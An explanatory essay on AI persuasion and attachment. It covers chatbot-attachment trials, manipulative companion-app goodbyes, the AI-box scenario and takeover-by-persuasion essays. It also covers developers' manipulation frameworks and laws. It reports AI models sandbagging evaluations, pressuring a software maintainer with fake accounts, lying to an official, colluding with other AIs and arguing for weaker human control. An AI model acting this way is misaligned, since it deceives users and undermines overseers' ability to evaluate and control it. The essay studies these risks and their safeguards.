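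People also become attached to general-purpose chatbots. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen by accident. For example, someone asks for help with an apology to their partner, mentions feeling guilty, and gets a kind reply. The next time they feel guilty, they may go to the chatbot first.

### What a month of conversation does

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's behaviour causes attachment. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, changed the internal activity h of a Llama model to

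h + λv,

where v is a direction associated with seeking a relationship and λ is the dose. At positive doses the chatbot joked, professed feelings and claimed experiences it had never had. At negative doses it was cold and formal.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses and asked them to talk with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

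| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 points |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 points |
| Reliance, such as acting on its advice | +2.7 points |

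These effects are causal. Attachment was strongest at a dose of 0.5, and the highest dose put people off. A typical model released in 2025 behaved like the Llama model at a dose of about 0.28, so companies could increase attachment by making their chatbots somewhat warmer.

People's enjoyment of the relationship-seeking versions faded sooner than their attachment. In the first conversation, people found these versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, their sadness at parting grew. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Some people would show this pattern by chance because their ratings vary from day to day, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more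 showed the pattern.

The change in beliefs about consciousness matters most for the AI box. A month with a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI is conscious, though nobody had set it up to argue for this. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief a month later. The chatbot did claim to have feelings, which may partly explain the change. A gatekeeper who came to believe that the AI was conscious would have a new reason to open the box, even if the AI had never asked to be let out.

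### Do chatbots make people lonely?

Lonely people may turn to chatbots, and chatbots may make people lonely. A survey would find the same correlation either way. In the Gallup survey of young people in 16 countries, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, as Gault noted. (Reports give the sample as more than 16,000, but Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, puts it at 15,925.)

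Most of these young people weren't isolated, however. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% had used AI as a companion. Even if everyone without such a friendship was among the AI users, at least

(33 − 7) / 33 ≈ 79%

of those users had a strong friendship as well.

OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week experiment with 981 people, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

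Participants who used ChatGPT more did worse on these measures, but they chose how much to use it, so this is only a correlation. Someone having a bad month may both talk to a chatbot more and see their friends less. On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start, but they had all used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether it helped.

A later analysis of the same experiment by Shi and colleagues did find a difference between the assigned topics. Among people assigned to personal conversations, the stated preference for discussing personal issues with an AI rose by 11.6%, while the preference for a human fell by 10.3%. Neither changed much among those assigned to non-personal topics. This is better evidence of an effect than the correlation with heavy use, though people may not act on the preference they state.

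Some benefits are real but seem short-lived. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a study led by De Freitas, people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring, but the chatbot users were significantly less lonely on four of the seven days. In the month-long British trial, relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation, but by the end they had helped with loneliness and mental health no more than the colder versions had.

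### What happens when users say goodbye

Companies that make companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and adverts, so they have a reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

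The audit doesn't show who was responsible for the clinging replies. A company may have designed them, or the model may have learned them from fiction. But Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

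| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds |
| Complaining that it hadn't had an answer | 55 seconds |
| Complaining that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds |
| Saying that it needed the user | 42 seconds |

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hint worked by making them curious, while anger led them to send more messages in response to every tactic. Many were being polite, including one participant who assured the chatbot as it kept pleading, "You have been more than enough."

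The extra 82 seconds from the hint would hardly matter to one user, but over a million goodbyes they add up to almost 23,000 hours. Companies also have less reason to avoid the hint than the other tactics, because in a further experiment needy and coercive replies made people more inclined to stop using an app, but the hint did not.

These results show that a chatbot can influence people as they try to leave, but they don't show that attachment causes this influence. The participants had started using the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier, and in another experiment the hint worked equally well after five minutes. The plea that relies most on a bond, "I need you", was among the weakest. It might work much better on someone who had talked to the same companion every day for a year, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't test such users.

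### Are attached users easier to persuade?

No published experiment seems to test directly whether attachment to a chatbot gives it influence. Such a test would have to create attachment in some people and not in others, then try to persuade both groups of the same thing. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's research, Gausen (2025) mentions that an AI might use the rapport it has built to persuade someone, but reports no experiment on this.

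There is some indirect evidence that attachment gives a chatbot influence. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people became more willing to follow the model's advice as they grew closer to it. Closeness may have caused this willingness, or good advice may have increased both. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people who felt one point closer to a chatbot gave €1.00 more to its charity. But generous people may feel closer to a chatbot that talks about helping others, so this doesn't show that closeness made people give more.

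A friendly tone isn't enough to give a chatbot influence. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on a flood-protection budget for an invented city. An AI assistant then argued against the experts' recommendation, using the same arguments with everyone. Adding greetings, praise and emojis made the assistant less persuasive but had no detectable effect on people's decisions. Warmth from a stranger can look like a sales technique, though, and someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may respond to it differently.

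The British trial's design could be extended to test whether attachment gives a chatbot influence. After a month with either a relationship-seeking or a relationship-avoiding chatbot, participants would read an identical argument from it about a policy they hadn't discussed. If changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, about 700 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Some participants should also get the argument from an unfamiliar chatbot, to separate trust in one companion from trust in AI generally. Beth Barnes has forecast that a companion could affect its user's opinions the way a charismatic partner would, but this remains a guess until someone runs such a test.

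Attachment might also give a chatbot influence by weakening other influences. Allan Brooks gave up his delusion after consulting a second chatbot, but a person who confides in only one companion may never ask for a second opinion. Shi and colleagues quote Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, who sued OpenAI after he died by suicide at 16. ChatGPT had told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything and was still his friend.

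### Losing a companion

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its app. Users reported something like grief, which De Freitas and colleagues take as a sign of deep emotional bonds. In March the company restored the feature for users who had joined before the change. Attachment gave users a reason to pressure the company, but the chatbot didn't have to persuade them of anything.

A year later Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. According to her complaint, he withdrew from the people around him as he grew closer to the character, which told him it loved him and in their last exchange asked him to come home to it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided how much the chatbot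 contributed to his death.

The case most like the AI box is the campaign to save GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected under the hashtag #Keep4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and described the old model as "like a friend of my heart". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, but withdrew it in February 2026 despite renewed protests.

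Attachment was only one of the motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign and found signs of attachment in 27% of them. Other users complained that they had built their work around GPT-4o, or that paying customers should be able to choose their tools. People make the same complaints when a company discontinues ordinary software. Posts under a hashtag also come from unusually committed users, so the 27% is weak evidence of how common attachment is among the hundreds of millions of other users.

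Many people pressed OpenAI to keep GPT-4o running, and for a while they succeeded. Some Spiral Personas had asked their users for publicity and rights, but there is no evidence that GPT-4o planned the campaign. When people love a model, some of them will defend it if its company tries to retire it, whether or not the model has any interest in survival. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher who considers this a safety concern in itself, because users may oppose the retirement of a model that is good at responding to their emotions. The concern would be much more serious if the company were retiring the model because it was dangerous.

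The campaign also shows that this kind of influence has limits. OpenAI kept GPT-4o for about six more months but then withdrew it, which it could not have done with an AI that had escaped.

### Why the AI box left this out

In the AI-box games, the gatekeeper was usually a wary stranger who talked to the AI player for a few hours, which left little time for affection to develop. The original argument was also about what a superior mind could say, not how the guard might come to feel. Some players did notice that feelings could be a danger. One, pinkgothic, won by appealing to the gatekeeper's compassion, and another, datawitch, lost to someone they lived with.

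How conversations are spread out may matter more than their total length. The British trial's twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to 100 to 200 minutes, about as long as one AI-box game. But they were spread over a month, which gave participants time to miss the conversations and look forward to more. This is only a possible explanation, because no study has compared one long session with many short ones of the same total length.

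Real guards would be more like the people in the trial than the players in the games, because they would talk to the same AI every day. They might grow fond of it even if it never mentioned release, and the petition experiments suggest that a sympathetic guard would need little persuasion to let it out.

One precaution is to replace guards before they become attached, but each new guard might be one of the few who are easy to persuade. As a compromise, the project could rotate a small group of guards it has already tested.

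## Who guards against AI persuasion now?

The gatekeeper's job now falls to many people, most of whom don't think of themselves as guards. The closest match to the AI-box gatekeeper is the staff who decide whether a company releases a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee. Companies sometimes hold a model back, as Google did in September 2026 when it released Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

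These people judge a model largely by its test results, so a model could get past them without persuading anyone, by deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and lists it among the risks it studies.

Other people make smaller decisions of the same kind:

- Outside evaluators test some models and report what they find.
- Officials decide whether to act on an AI's advice. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network.
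- Maintainers decide which changes go into shared software. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model used fake accounts to pressure one of them.
- Users decide what an assistant may open, send or delete.

Officials and maintainers are expected to accept most of the advice and changes they see, and they would be useless if they rejected everything. A persuader only has to slip one bad request in among many good ones, which should be easier than winning over someone determined to refuse, like the gatekeeper in the AI-box game.

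### Would a small advantage be enough?

The 2026 essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* builds on this point. It asks readers to picture a persuasive AI as a busy politician's adviser rather than as a salesman. The adviser is nearly always right. When the politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI falsely reports that a longtime aide is disloyal. A think tank's graphs and many emails from constituents seem to support the claim, but they all trace back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the opposing evidence, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

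The AI in this story doesn't need brilliant arguments, because its useful work has earned it more trust than the aide has. The essay claims that such an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. The essay also assumes the worst case, in which several AIs work together against their users and nobody has prepared for it.

A second essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, describes an AI that acts through human proxies. Some people have taken over countries with ordinary human persuasiveness, so a superintelligence could back several ambitious people and put more effort into those who made progress. The essay predicts that the heads of AI companies would be among the first targets, because they want to believe that their creations are good.

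The essay also reports a friend's reply that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", in which people notice strange events and push back. In the friend's view, a society adapts to an attack while it is happening, unlike a computer, which can be hacked suddenly. The essay answers that societies have often failed to adapt during a crisis, and that an AI could wait for one.

The historical examples show that a takeover by persuasion is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it works, since most people with such ambitions fail. Rivals would probably have persuasive AI too, and one reader of the essay thought this might spread power more evenly. Another reader asked what an AI would do with power if it still needed humans to keep civilization running. Someone answered that it would convince everybody that AI was safe, speed up robot production, and take over later.

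Whether institutions notice depends heavily on how often the AI lies. Suppose, for illustration, that officials check one in twenty of the surprising things an AI tells them. They then have a 5% chance of catching a single lie. If the AI tells one lie in each of 50 offices, and the checks are independent, the chance that somebody catches at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The friend's reply is therefore strong against mass manipulation but weak against a single lie told at the right moment. Catching a false statement also helps only if people recognize it as a lie, and the first essay raises the possibility that officials would dismiss it as an ordinary mistake.

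That essay suggests having rival AIs check each other's claims and keeping a government's AIs from sharing one large memory. It argues that these measures probably wouldn't be enough, partly because officials who distrust a very capable adviser will work more slowly than those who trust it. But organizations already audit treasurers they trust completely, and it seems worth working slightly more slowly to check AI advice on dismissals, weapons or access to other AI systems just as routinely.

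### What the developers have promised

OpenAI once planned for almost exactly the danger in the AI-box argument. Its first safety framework, from 2023, covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI reserved the highest level of persuasion risk for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The strong claim about the box is similar, but it concerns one guard instead of nearly everybody.

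In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. Its recent models had already reached the "medium" level, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

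OpenAI's main reason was that persuasion didn't fit the framework's new criteria. The framework now covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI didn't say which criteria persuasion failed. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels that show where a picture or video came from.

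Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called dropping persuasion from the framework the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had considered persuasion one of the best parts of the original framework, and noted that other companies' frameworks lacked it.

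OpenAI's reasoning works fairly well for political persuasion, which usually happens slowly and gives opponents a chance to answer. It works badly when the person being persuaded controls something dangerous. Persuading one employee to copy a model's weights to an outside computer could take an afternoon, and nobody could undo it. The framework covers part of this danger under "long-range autonomy", which includes deceiving people when a task requires it. But OpenAI only researches that ability and doesn't track it as closely as it tracks help with biological weapons.

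Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite, announcing a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. The announcement presented the threshold as a way to apply the company's earlier research on manipulation. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations, including some with human participants.

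*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine such studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told models to manipulate people on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. The models were least successful on health, and success in one area didn't predict success in another. If a model fails to manipulate people about investments, a developer therefore can't conclude that it would also fail with a lonely teenager or a software maintainer.

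In April 2026 Google revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* but still called the manipulation threshold exploratory. The revised framework also advises against costly security for models that reach the threshold, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI dropped its persuasion category for much the same reason.

Google's threshold also excludes the AI-box scenario, because the threshold covers people misusing a model, not a model persuading people for its own ends. For misuse risks, Google requires safeguards on a model's behaviour only when outsiders get access. A model that won over an employee before release would come under a different heading, on whether a model can get around human oversight.

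In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be a risk, but made no commitments about them because it thought the ability wasn't well enough understood. Its main rule on the subject, in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, is that the model should not influence people in ways that exploit their weaknesses or bypass their judgment. This rule covers more situations than a threshold for catastrophic harm, including private conversations, but it protects people only to the extent that training gets Claude to follow it.

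Manipulation returned to OpenAI's official list of risks on 28 May 2026, when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three before it releases a model. For manipulation, it has set no risk levels, calls its approach exploratory, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

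Monitoring is much more likely to catch a propaganda campaign that uses thousands of accounts than an adviser that slowly changes one person's mind, because each of the adviser's messages may look like ordinary help. Shen and colleagues found that existing detection tools couldn't show how much such an adviser had changed people's beliefs.

### Will a model argue for anything?

A developer can also train a model to refuse when someone tells it to argue for something terrible. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested whether models refuse, using 100 statements in each of six categories. The categories ranged from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories, weakening human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as joining a terrorist group. The researchers told each model to persuade a user of a statement. Another model played the user, who started out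 disagreeing, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade.

The test counts attempts to persuade, whether or not they would work. This avoids the ethical problem of trying terrorist recruitment on real people. It also counts arguments that fail with one reader but may succeed with another.

Leading models almost always refused direct requests for help with a crime, but many agreed to persuade someone else to commit one, which showed a gap in their training. Even the most cautious model in the August 2025 results tried to persuade someone in roughly a quarter of the plainly harmful cases.

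Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that two companies had largely closed the gap by February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever argued for the plainly harmful statements. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for almost all of them, although the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so only 35% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from about 90% to about 25% when the researchers let it reason for longer, but a malicious user would choose the setting with less reasoning.

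Google's tests also found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave no sign that the model was more effective at it. But Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled on average, and that the study had too few participants to tell whether the increase was due to chance.

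All these models now have successors. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a chapter on harmful manipulation, with testing by outsiders, but its tests of safeguards against misuse cover cyberattacks and weapons, not manipulation. This may simply be because Argon did not reach the manipulation threshold at which Google's framework requires such safeguards.

The category most relevant to the AI box is arguing for weaker human control. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to do this, or to argue for conspiracy theories, only 15% to 20% of the time. A model that refuses nearly all requests to promote violence may therefore still argue for its own freedom.

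The test also explicitly tells the model to argue for something, so a model that persuades people without being told to, or flatters a user into a delusion, could still pass. Training a model to refuse does little about persuasion on ordinary subjects, such as taxes, where most people would want the model to help. Someone who can download a model's weights can usually train the refusals away.

### Do warnings help?

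Users may still resist a model that is willing to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may show only one side of an issue. The participants then talked with a model that argued against their view. GPT-4.1 argued about housing in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the second.

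The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would take, but this gave them no detectable extra protection. The warning didn't clearly reduce people's general trust in AI, so it seems to have made them more careful in these conversations without putting them off chatbots.

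The 48% may be somewhat flattering. Without a warning, opinions moved by 8.4 points on average, and the average reduction was 2.1 points. Since

2.1 / 8.4 = 0.25,

this calculation suggests that the warning removed about a quarter of the effect, not half. The answers differ because the models' success varied widely between topics, and the two ways of averaging give the topics different weights. Either result would be good for a few sentences of text that cost almost nothing.

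But people read the warning immediately before a single conversation, and the experiments didn't test whether the protection lasts. People might ignore the warning by the hundredth time, as most of us do with cookie notices. The experiments also didn't test persuasion that does people good. A warning would do harm as well as good if it halved the effect of a chatbot arguing against a false conspiracy theory.

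Warnings also work better against some dangers than others. They prepare people for an opponent, but a person in a belief spiral sees the chatbot as an ally that has recognized their talent. Allan Brooks had plenty of doubts, but he asked ChatGPT to settle them. Making the model less sycophantic would probably help someone like him more than a warning would. A gatekeeper would already know everything in the warning, and the people who lost AI-box games knew the other player was trying to persuade them.

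Instructing a model to use only accurate arguments greatly weakened its case for conspiracy theories. This safeguard requires nothing of the user, but it works only if the chatbot's operator wants to protect people.

### What the law covers

Several laws on manipulation and companion chatbots are already in force:

| Law | In force since | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques | February 2025 | Bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Influence through honest but one-sided argument, and small effects on many people |
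| New York's law on AI companions | November 2025 | Requires a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the companion isn't human | Attachment in people who already know this |
| California's law on companion chatbots | January 2026 | Requires a similar plan, disclosure where users could mistake the chatbot for a person, and extra protection for minors | Most influence on adults who know it is a chatbot |

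The European ban applies to a technique's effect as well as its purpose, so a company can't escape it just by saying it meant no harm. But proving that a chatbot caused the harm will often be hard. Even the clinical studies of delusions, which had full medical records, couldn't establish cause.

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may help users who are confused about what they are talking to. They probably do little to reduce attachment, as the reaction of Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary to ELIZA suggests.

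The European Union also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The evaluation organization METR has published a template for the safety frameworks these companies write that lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. Pressure from regulators has had some effect, since OpenAI restored harmful manipulation as a category in a document it wrote for them. But it is easier for the law to make a company assess manipulation than to supply a good test for it.

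In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they check companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. CBS News reported that in October 2026 the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. These inquiries require the companies to answer questions but don't, by themselves, require changes to their chatbots.

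Consumer law protects customers, but the original gatekeeper worked for the project that built the AI. California's separate law on advanced AI models comes closer to that situation because it deals with catastrophic risks, including loss of control. OpenAI wrote a framework partly to comply with this law, and the framework covers some uses of models inside the company, where a model might get around oversight. Its three levels of loss-of-control risk describe how well a model can work alone, deceive people and evade monitoring, but they don't mention persuading an employee to help.
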